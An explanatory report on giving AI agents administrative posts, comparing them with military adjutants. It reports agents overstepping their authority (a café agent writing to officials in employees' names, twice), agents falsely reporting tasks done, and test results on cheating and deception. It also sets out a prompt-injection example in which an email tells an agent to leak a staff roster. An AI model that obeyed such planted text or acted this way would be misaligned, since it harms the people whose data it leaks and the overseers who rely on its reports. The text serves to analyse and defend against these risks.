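The stricter check helps only if the reviewer stays attentive with three times as much to read and a real problem in only one message out of eleven. Dykstra expects the reviewer to become less attentive. People designed meetings, sign-offs and audits for the pace of human work, and agents produce enough to overwhelm these processes.

Reducing the number of messages that need judgment would probably help more. If 400 of the 500 go out as fixed forms with no wording from the agent, only 100 need the check. Assuming all ten policy messages are among those 100, the check holds 14 messages a day, and 68% of them set policy. It still misses one policy message every two days, but the reviewer has less than half as much to read and good reason to expect a problem in each held message.

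A real check probably misses the same sort of message repeatedly, such as a new deadline phrased as a reminder, rather than missing messages at random as the arithmetic assumes. An agent that can reword a held message and try again will find wording that the check misses, even if it is only trying to finish its work. Held messages should therefore go to a person, and the agent should not be able to send another version in the meantime. The check also covers only one message at a time, so it would miss the thirty replies about carrying over leave, which someone would have to read together.

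### Incoming mail and the confused deputy

An agent that answers mail reads messages that anyone can send. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. A language model receives its real instructions and the contents of an email as text in the same context, and it may not tell them apart.

Suppose an agent receives an email, apparently from a staffing supplier, with a question about an invoice and, further down, an instruction to attach the current night roster to the reply. The sender has no right to see the roster, but the agent is allowed to read rosters and write to suppliers, so it can send the roster without exceeding either permission.

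Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone tricks it into using its legitimate permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler (a program that translates code) that could write to a protected folder to record usage statistics. The folder also contained the billing file. When a user asked the compiler to save output under that file's name, it overwrote the billing records.

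The intersection formula for an agent's permissions may not stop it from following a false instruction to send a roster to a supplier. Because the agent is handling the director's mail, the system checks its actions against the director's rights, and the director is allowed to send the roster. The check on what the task needs should block the attachment, but a model that has accepted the false instruction may treat it as part of the task.

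People fall for such tricks too, and a junior clerk might well have sent the roster. But Dykstra argues that agents are easier targets. Manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which organisations recognise as an attack and train staff to resist, whereas anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try to steer it.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how someone used a Morse code message to trick two AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. A filter for suspicious phrases in plain English would probably have missed the message.

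There seems to be no measured rate for 2026 that shows how often such attacks succeed against an agent handling a real office's mail. Dykstra describes the kinds of attack without measuring them. A rate from a supplier's tests would depend on the model, the tools it could use and how hard the testers tried, so a hospital should ask about all of these before relying on it. Repeated attempts also make a low rate less comforting than it looks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

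```
probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. An identical message may fail every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this estimate.

An organisation can limit the damage an injected instruction could do. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's review, checks where sensitive values in an agent's request came from. A check like this could let the agent take a recipient's address from the staff directory but not from the body of an email.

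The organisation could also divide the work between two components. One reads outside mail and passes on only a few fields, such as an invoice number. The other writes replies from those fields, without access to the mail itself. An attacker can still supply a false invoice number but cannot ask for the roster. But this agent cannot answer an unusual letter, so a person has to.

The harm an injected instruction can do also depends on the agent's sending authority. It can make a draft-only agent write a bad letter, but a person would still have to send it. An agent that can send mail freely could send the same letter to every supplier before anyone checked it.

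### An internal AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers can also misuse an AI tool by taking over a computer that has access to it. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The hackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, in one case through a fake job interview. They then used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft.

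This account does not mention planted instructions in anything the tool read, so the theft is not evidence about prompt injection. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element. The other steps, including malicious software, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, did not require a model.

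The case matters for an agent administrator because the tool presumably received its requests from a real employee's computer. If attackers control Dr Osei's laptop, they can approve a tasking in her name, and the sending service will give it a genuine label and a valid signature. Requiring her to confirm important taskings on a separate device would at least prevent attackers from sending them with control of her laptop alone.

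### When outsiders may rely on what an agent says

Staff can learn the limits of an agent's role, but a patient or supplier may not know them. The law distinguishes actual authority, which an organisation gives its agent, from apparent authority, which arises when the organisation's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it.

A shop owner might privately tell an assistant never to give more than 10% off. If the assistant sells a coat at 20% off, the customer can usually keep the bargain, because the owner put the assistant behind the counter and the customer could not have known the limit. The shop does not have to honour a deal made by a stranger who pretends to work there, because the owner did nothing to make the pretence believable.

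*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, applies this idea to software. A chatbot's actual authority lies in its protocols and scripts, but its branded interface and official role give customers reason to rely on it. An agent that writes from a hospital's address is in much the same position. A delegation letter in the director's files is a private limit, like the owner's instruction about discounts. (The US federal government is an exception, because an official's unauthorised promise generally does not bind it.)

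#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known chatbot case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reached a similar result by a different legal route. Jake Moffatt needed to fly across Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot advised that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. But a page linked from its answer stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was refused.

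Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

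The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. It did not decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority to promise a discount. Moffatt recovered the difference between the two fares, about what enforcing the promise would have produced. The distinction could matter in other cases, because apparent authority can hold an organisation to a promise even if it took reasonable care. The decision also carries limited weight. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* remarked that the rules on corporate liability for AI probably won't come from a small claims court.

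#### Later rulings

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered a similar argument. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a German cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor had that qualification, and the company's website had never said they did. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct and ordered the company to stop making the claims.

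The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court replied that the company had enough control over it, noting that the company had easily corrected the problem after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. By this reasoning, an organisation that already checks its agent's outgoing mail would struggle to deny that it controls what the agent sends.

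The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer errors than humans. It did not decide what would happen if a user's leading question had prompted the false answer. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements in AI-generated overviews and treated the overviews as the operator's own content.

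A Chinese court was much less willing to hold a company to its chatbot's promises. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the court did not regard an AI as capable of acting as an agent or representative, so the promise did not bind the provider. Another reason, Sixth Tone reports, was that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf.

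An organisation with an agent administrator is unlikely to get much protection from the Hangzhou ruling. The app in that case was answering a question about a university that its provider did not run, and a reasonable person might doubt that it could promise 100,000 yuan. A hospital's agent, by contrast, writes about the hospital's own business, and if its messages carry the words "FOR THE DIRECTOR", the hospital would find it hard to argue that it never authorised the agent to speak for anyone.

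DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision on a comparable case as of June. A California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

Until courts settle these questions, a hospital should assume that outsiders may be able to hold it to what its agent writes. The label can reduce this risk by stating the agent's limits. A supplier would struggle to show that it reasonably relied on a price increase if the message granting it also stated that the agent cannot agree prices. The limit should appear in the message itself, because Air Canada was held liable even though a correct page was one click away. A general warning not to rely on anything the agent writes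 would be less useful, since suppliers would have to phone a person to confirm every message.

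## How AI agents have behaved in administrative posts

AI agents have held real jobs since 2025, mostly in small shops that AI companies set up as experiments. These agents set prices, hired staff and spent money, so they had much wider powers than an agent administrator would have. Their record is therefore better evidence of what agents do with broad permissions than of whether they would stay within narrow ones. It still includes several cases in which an agent exceeded its authority, and one in which people directed the agent more than its job title suggested.

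### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent nicknamed Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. It had a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas make the coffee and receive their instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

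The agent's permissions covered almost everything except the physical work. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on the company's post of 4 May, reports that the agent read the lease, listed urgent tasks, advertised jobs, rejected an applicant it thought underqualified, and hired two baristas. It also made deals with a customer, who paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup, which paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. In a hospital, commitments like these would need someone with authority to make contracts.

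In the incident most relevant to signature authority, the café's agent wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did so again under a different colleague's name. The Marine Corps order on correspondence forbids anyone, even a clerk with good intentions, to sign for another person without written authority.

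The agent apparently wanted a quick reply rather than more power, but the official reading the email still saw a named person vouching for statements that person may never have seen. The second email also shows how little an instruction can do to correct an agent. The agent may have thought the instruction covered only the first employee's name, or it may have lost track of the instruction. In either case, a mail service that fills in the sender's name itself would have prevented part of the problem, though the agent could still have typed a colleague's name at the end of the message.

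Poor memory caused many of the café's other troubles. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, and a barista came in at 5 a.m. on his day off for one of the resulting emergency deliveries. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an order drops out of the window, the agent forgets placing it. An agent like this is unlikely to gain influence the way a long-serving chief clerk does, by remembering what earlier commanders promised, but it may forget the limits on its authority as easily as it forgets what it has bought.

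Some of the agent's mistakes made work for people outside the café. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent applied to the police for outdoor seating. It enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When the agent made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". A supplier who sees that word will probably put other work aside, much as the first sergeants did when the adjutant phoned about dental checks. Willison argues that the operators of such experiments should have a person check any action that affects other people before the agent takes it.

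Early reports made the café look financially healthier than it was. Its sales in the first two weeks were 44,000 kronor, about $4,700. An Associated Press report carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) in May put sales at more than $5,700 but found that less than $5,000 of the budget remained after heavy setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the charges for running the agent's model matched or exceeded sales. These poor sales are a reason to distrust conclusions based on an agent's first weeks in a post, though they are not evidence about influence.

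### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs also runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, through an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a setup with few restrictions. The company leased the premises for three years, gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and tasked it with setting up a shop there and running it profitably. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and runs the premises through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles customer engagement and vendor relations. In Andon Labs' shops and cafés, a lead agent directs sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

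Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a page in the agent's voice, responds to a request for logs separating human decisions from AI ones. The agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to ask "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a dismissal in August suggests that people made more of the decisions than the page implies.

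The employee in question had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook the agent had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a written warning, and repeated lateness could end in dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' post of 14 August, in which the company described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The company also admitted that it had to remind the agent to act. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that the agent first recommended only a formal warning. Together, the reports give roughly this sequence:

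| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Write the attendance policy | The agent |
| Notice that the agent had stopped applying it | Andon Labs staff |
| Ask the agent whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommend a formal warning | The agent |
| Point out that the employee had already had warnings | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommend dismissal | The agent |
| Review the recommendation and dismiss the employee | Andon Labs staff |

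Real authority over this dismissal seems to have lain mostly with Andon Labs, whose staff raised the matter, framed the question and supplied a fact that probably changed the agent's answer. An adjutant who asks whether a captain is really the right fit suggests a reply, as does a person who asks an agent a similar question. A hospital director could likewise prompt an agent until it recommends an unpopular decision, then tell staff that the system had proposed it.

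According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs said that human managers intervene only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Forgiving a late employee is neither, so the company departed from its stated rule by intervening over it. Anyone who relied on the rule would have overestimated the agent's independence. The usual worry about human adjutants is the opposite, that the written rules understate their part in decisions.

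Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, so the recommendation was probably not a quirk of one model. But if the replay included the staff's prompts, it tested how models answer a leading question, not whether they would have noticed the lateness unprompted. The reports disagree on which model ran the shop, with Stan naming Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star naming Claude Opus 4.8.

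Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI agent's judgment alone. Similarly, when a civilian runs an Army garrison, an officer keeps the powers the civilian may not hold. Some employees still disliked the shop's arrangement, and Ynetnews quotes descriptions of it as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 over about five months. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blamed the agent's leniency and lack of business sense. An administrator's leniency also changes policy. While the agent overlooked one person's lateness, that person was in effect under a different handbook rule from everyone else, though nobody had decided to make an exception.

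### Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with Andon Labs in its own offices. In the first phase, Anthropic told an agent named Claudius that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit from it. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item cost. Anthropic still withheld access to payments, so that the agent had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks with losses became rare during this phase.

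Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than a hundred.

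```
share of requests approved = 8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%
```

The manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. These gave up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. From the discount figures alone, the shop would have appeared much stricter than before.

A manager whose subordinate makes only sensible requests should approve nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 89% does not prove that the shopkeeper controlled its manager. Anthropic, however, suspected that the shop had started to make money despite the manager. It noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

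The two agents had much the same aims, so Aghion and Tirole's α was probably close to 1. A high α is normally a reason for a superior to delegate. It did not help the shop's human owners, because the manager was supposed to protect their interests but mostly shared the shopkeeper's inclinations. An organisation that appoints one agent to approve another's requests should at least find out whether the two run on the same model.

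The shopkeeper sometimes exceeded its authority while trying to solve a problem. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, it backed down and replied that the idea would have needed the manager's approval anyway. Another time, both agents were ready to agree a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

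Both times, someone who happened to be reading the conversation knew the rule and spoke up. The experiment took place largely in company chat channels, where someone is likely to do so. When an agent emails one nurse or one supplier, nobody else sees the message, and the recipient may be the person least likely to object to a generous offer.

During a vote on the manager's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a boss and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The people running the project had to put Seymour back in charge. Being wrong about its principal is more serious for an agent than getting a price wrong, which causes one small loss, because the agent may then obey the wrong person in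 every later task. An agent's principals therefore need to be named in its grant, where nobody can change them by talking to the agent.

The changes that helped most would be familiar to an adjutant. Anthropic made its shopkeeping agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and gave orders for custom clothing to a separate agent with its own tools. It concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. This is modest evidence for giving an agent administrator a narrow post with fixed procedures. Anthropic changed several things at once, including the model, and staff had also grown tired of pressing the agent for bargains, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, they found new ways to get goods for free.

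### Agents with email and shared workspaces

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a setting closer to an office. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, file storage, access to a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some in good faith and some trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases.

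Agents followed instructions from people who did not own them and disclosed sensitive information. Several also reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent could not delete the email containing it, so it reset its own email setup and reported success, though the email remained on the provider's server.

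Most of these cases show outsiders gaining influence over an agent, not an agent gaining influence over its owner. But a false report of success also affects the owner, who will stop checking a task that seems finished. The researchers were looking for failures, so the eleven selected cases cannot show how often such failures happen in ordinary work. Two weeks is also too short to see whether people come to depend on an agent's reports.

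### A Wikipedia bot that lost some of its authority

People sometimes reduce the authority of an automated administrator. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that evaluated contributors' edits to Wikipedia and sometimes overruled them. It caught about 70% of vandalism. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders during the bot's approval process. When contributors objected to the bot's role, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority, and created formal ways to challenge its judgments.

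ClueBot was far simpler than a modern AI agent, but its job was administrative and it had power over other people's work. Contributors could resist it because its decisions were visible and they had a public place to argue about them. If an agent puts a nurse's leave request at the bottom of a private list, the nurse may never learn that there was anything to challenge. The debates also took place while Wikipedia was still deciding whether to accept the bot. People may object less to a program they have relied on for years.

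### Tests of whether agents keep to the task

Shops and offices produce stories, and controlled tests produce rates. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on tasks, across 25 scenarios. These are the three lowest and two highest rates among the models that reports on the tracker name:

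| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so the developer's name is a poor predictor of how an agent will behave. A hospital that switched from one to the other to save money could end up with a much less trustworthy administrator, even if the account, permissions and delegation letter stayed the same. This is a strong reason to require a new letter for each new model.

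These rates do not apply directly to office work. Test designers tend to choose situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, whereas an agent has little to gain by cheating when it confirms a nurse's leave dates. But an office generates many more tasks than a test does. If the lowest rate did apply, an agent with 500 tasks a day would cheat on about four.

In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

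Trouble with authorised tasks resembles what a commander fears from an adjutant who ignores the delegation letter. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI solved the earlier problem, because the behaviour that worried OpenAI may differ from the cheating Gray Swan looks for.

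Cheating on a task is also different from gathering influence. An agent that opens ten of forty leave files and marks them all as checked has cheated, but it may have no more say over who gets leave than before. Suppose another agent reads all forty files and describes each one accurately. If the director gradually stops opening the files and signs whatever this agent proposes, the agent gains authority without cheating. A low cheating rate could even speed up this change, because people have good reason to rely on an administrator that does honest work.

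Cheating can still help an agent keep influence it ought to lose. The director would start reading the files again after learning that the first agent had skipped thirty of them, but has no reason to while the false marks go unnoticed.

### Models that prefer their own work

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and compared the results with the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met that standard on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work, and this lapse in judgment may matter more for influence than the cheating rates do.

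An author with this bias does limited harm, since readers can make up their own minds. The bias becomes influence when the same agent also decides which proposals reach the director. Suppose four ward managers and an agent each write a plan for the winter roster, and the agent forwards the one it thinks best. With invented numbers for 100 such contests:

```
agent's plan really is the best                     20
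agent picks its own plan over a better one          15
agent's plans that reach the director     20 + 15 = 35
share of these that beat a better plan    15 / 35 ≈ 43%
```

The director sees 35 competent plans from the agent and none of the 15 better ones it rejected, so the agent looks like a good planner. The managers may conclude that writing plans is a waste of time, and the next round will then have fewer good alternatives to compare.

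Epoch's result comes from research tasks at one organisation, and a model that judges its own research too kindly may be fairer about rosters or awards. The risk is also fairly easy to reduce by having the agent only collect the managers' plans and pass them all on, so that it has no work of its own to favour. Using a second agent as the judge is less certain to help, since a model may also favour work by another copy of itself.

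### Influence over months

No published study appears to have measured an AI agent's influence on its principal over a period of months. The closest candidates for such a study are Andon Labs' businesses, which have run long enough. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company deploys autonomous organisations to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. The public information about the café and the shop is mainly sales, balances and individual incidents. Measuring influence would require data on how often people followed the agent's recommendations and what they would have chosen without them.

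The design of these experiments also makes influence hard to see. Petersson told reporters that the lab's oversight was meant to let the agent show what it could do, not to steer it in real time. Because the owner hands over the decisions from the start, such an experiment cannot show whether a director who intends to keep deciding would gradually stop doing so.

Anthropic's count of approvals and refusals comes closest to measuring a subordinate's influence, because it records how often a superior accepted a subordinate's requests. But the superior was another AI agent, and the published figures give only one ratio for the whole period, so they do not show whether the superior became more compliant over time. There seems to be no similar study of human adjutants, so nobody can yet say whether an agent would gain influence faster or more slowly than a captain in the same office.

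### Military headquarters

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. Staff can use it to research questions and draft or summarise documents. In March 2026 GenAI.mil gained a Google tool that lets users build agents for repetitive office tasks without writing code.

Someone who builds an agent for their own desk normally starts each task, reads the result and decides what to do with it. So most of this work is probably closer to the draft-only level of sending authority than to a separate administrative post. For example, an adjutant who asks Gemini to summarise four captains' files still gives the summary to the commander as the adjutant's own work.

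Even this arrangement can shift influence to the model. When the adjutant wrote the summary, he or she had read the files and could answer the commander's questions about them. If a model writes the summary and the adjutant only corrects the wording, perhaps nobody has read the files. The commander would be relying on the model's choice of what to leave out while believing it was the adjutant's.

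The Army's personnel branch has made its ambitions for AI public, but there is less evidence of agents at work. The senior leaders at the AGCRA meeting encouraged personnel officers to use AI but gave no agent any authority. No public Army document seems to describe an agent that has its own post in an S-1 section or is authorized to sign "FOR THE COMMANDER".

Proposals from outside the services go much further. One is *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that headquarters still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time and have become too large and slow. They expect agents to take over routine staff work, shorten planning and allow smaller command posts. They compared different ways of organising such a staff, using scenarios of a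 Chinese campaign against Taiwan, and favoured an "adaptive" design in which people and agents continually revise the plan together.

The CSIS study explores designs for planning military operations and is not a record of a working headquarters. Its agents would work more like an operations section than an adjutant. But a smaller staff would also affect the adjutant's post, because other officers help limit an adjutant's influence. If agents running on a single model replaced many of those officers, the commander would have fewer independent sources of information and would be closer to the position of Weber's absolute monarch.

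## Where an AI agent differs from a human adjutant

Written rules are only part of what keeps an adjutant within bounds. An adjutant who misuses the commander's name can lose rank, pay or liberty. Adjutants also tire by evening and will probably have a different job in two years. These other limits don't apply to an AI agent given the same rules, though an organisation that uses one gets some limits that armies never had, such as a record of every file the agent opens.

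### Responsibility and punishment

If an adjutant signs a false report, the commander can reprimand them, write them a poor evaluation, or start proceedings that end in a court-martial. Dykstra points out that an organisation can question a colleague who approved something, and that the colleague already has legal and professional duties. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible for the approval unless the organisation has decided who will be.

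*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, argues that sanctions work through a person's body, assets and feelings, and that an agent has none of these in the usual sense. Sanctioning an agent after the event therefore has no demonstrated effect on what it does next.

It is also unclear what to punish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers punishing a single instance (one running copy of a model), but a user could open a new chat and repeat the offence. Punishing the whole model would affect copies that had done nothing wrong. If a hospital deletes the agent that handles leave because it wrote a bad letter, a replacement running on the same model may write the same letter. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent might also copy itself under new credentials to escape a sanction, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close a business to avoid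 its liabilities and carry on under a new name.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a sanction can work on an agent that has no feelings. If a penalty makes an agent's goal harder to reach, a competent agent will avoid the conduct that triggers it. They propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each could hold property and be sued. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those running such a company would have a reason to keep it from incurring penalties. A court could fine the company without working out which copy of which model was at fault.

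This proposal suits agents with budgets and long-term aims, and an agent administrator should have neither. If a hospital gave property to an agent that handles leave so that it could threaten to take the property away, the agent would have an interest of its own, which the post is meant to exclude. The part of the proposal more useful to a hospital is thin identity, Arbel and colleagues' term for linking every action to a human who can answer for it.

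However, naming that person does not ensure that the agent behaves well. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that people around an agent often treat its owner as responsible, but the agent does not reliably act as if it were accountable to that owner. Fining the director affects the agent's next letter only if the director then changes something about the agent.

Punishment can also reform, and an organisation may do better at reforming an agent than a captain because it can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove a permission or return to an earlier model. But somebody has to notice the problem first, whereas fear of punishment can influence a captain even when nobody is watching. An organisation with an agent therefore has to rely more on controls that apply before the agent acts.

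### Oaths, unlawful orders and careers

US officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath contains no promise to obey the commander. At a court-martial, an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. If a colonel tells the adjutant to backdate an evaluation so that it reaches the promotion board, the adjutant risks prosecution by signing it, but can refuse and take the matter to an inspector general.

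An agent may also refuse, because developers train models to decline some improper requests. But it has sworn no oath and cannot be charged with an offence, and its refusal depends on whether its training covers the case. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a model's tendency to please users and follow instructions will make it less likely to challenge a request. They compare this with an "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience wide enough to stop junior people from voicing concerns.

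The aviation research was about people, though, and concern for a career can discourage an adjutant from refusing an improper request as well as from misbehaving. The colonel who wants the evaluation backdated also has a say in the adjutant's own evaluation, whereas an agent has no promotion to lose. An organisation can also test an agent with hundreds of improper requests before appointing it, which it could not do with a human adjutant.

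A well-trained agent might be harder to pressure than a nervous lieutenant. But a director whose agent refuses a request can reword it, or start a new session in which the agent has no memory of the first attempt, and keep trying until the agent agrees. A human adjutant would remember being asked and could testify about it. An organisation can replace some of this protection by having its software report every refusal to someone outside the director's office.

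### The developer as a further source of direction

An adjutant answers to one chain of command, but an agent's conduct depends on both its principal's instructions and the company that trains and updates the model. Arbel and colleagues list several stages of training, the operator's standing instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories as influences on an agent's goals. The hospital supplies only some of these influences, and Arbel and colleagues argue that no human fully controls or observes them all.

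The developer's influence on an agent can be welcome. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which a hospital would want. But the hospital did not direct that training and depends on Anthropic to maintain it.

Adjutants, like AI agents, bring outside training to the job. The Army's personnel school teaches them, and their branch may have its own ideas about how an office should run. But the Army is responsible for the school, the adjutant and the commander. An AI agent's developer is a separate business with other customers, and it can change the agent's behaviour while the agent is in use.

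Suppose an update makes a model slightly more agreeable because users rated friendly answers higher. The next month, the hospital's leave agent describes weak requests more generously, and ward managers approve more of them. The director has not changed the leave policy, but the developer in effect has, without knowing it. A developer that charges by use also has an incentive to encourage dependence, because it earns more when offices rely on its agents for more of their work. That incentive is not evidence that any developer does so.

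A hospital can keep a fixed version of the model and test each update on past requests before switching. It could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, so that the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Neither approach removes anything the developer trained into the model, and comparing two versions will not reveal a bias they share.

### One model in many offices

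An adjutant who slightly favours some soldiers affects one unit, but if a thousand offices use the same AI model, they may all favour the same kind of person.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each receive 200 leave requests a year from part-time staff that could reasonably be approved or refused, and half are normally approved. An agent's summaries make these requests look slightly less urgent, and the approval rate falls to 48%. Now suppose human administrators handle the requests instead. Each has a bias of the same size, but a random half of them favour part-time staff and the other half are biased against them.

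```
lost approvals in one hospital                  200 × 0.02 = 4
lost approvals in 1,000 hospitals, one model    1,000 × 4  = 4,000
typical net difference, 1,000 separate biases   √1,000 × 4 ≈ 126
```

The human administrators change about as many decisions as the agent, but most of their biases cancel out across the part-time staff. A nurse who moves to another hospital may also find a more sympathetic administrator there, but the agent would be the same.

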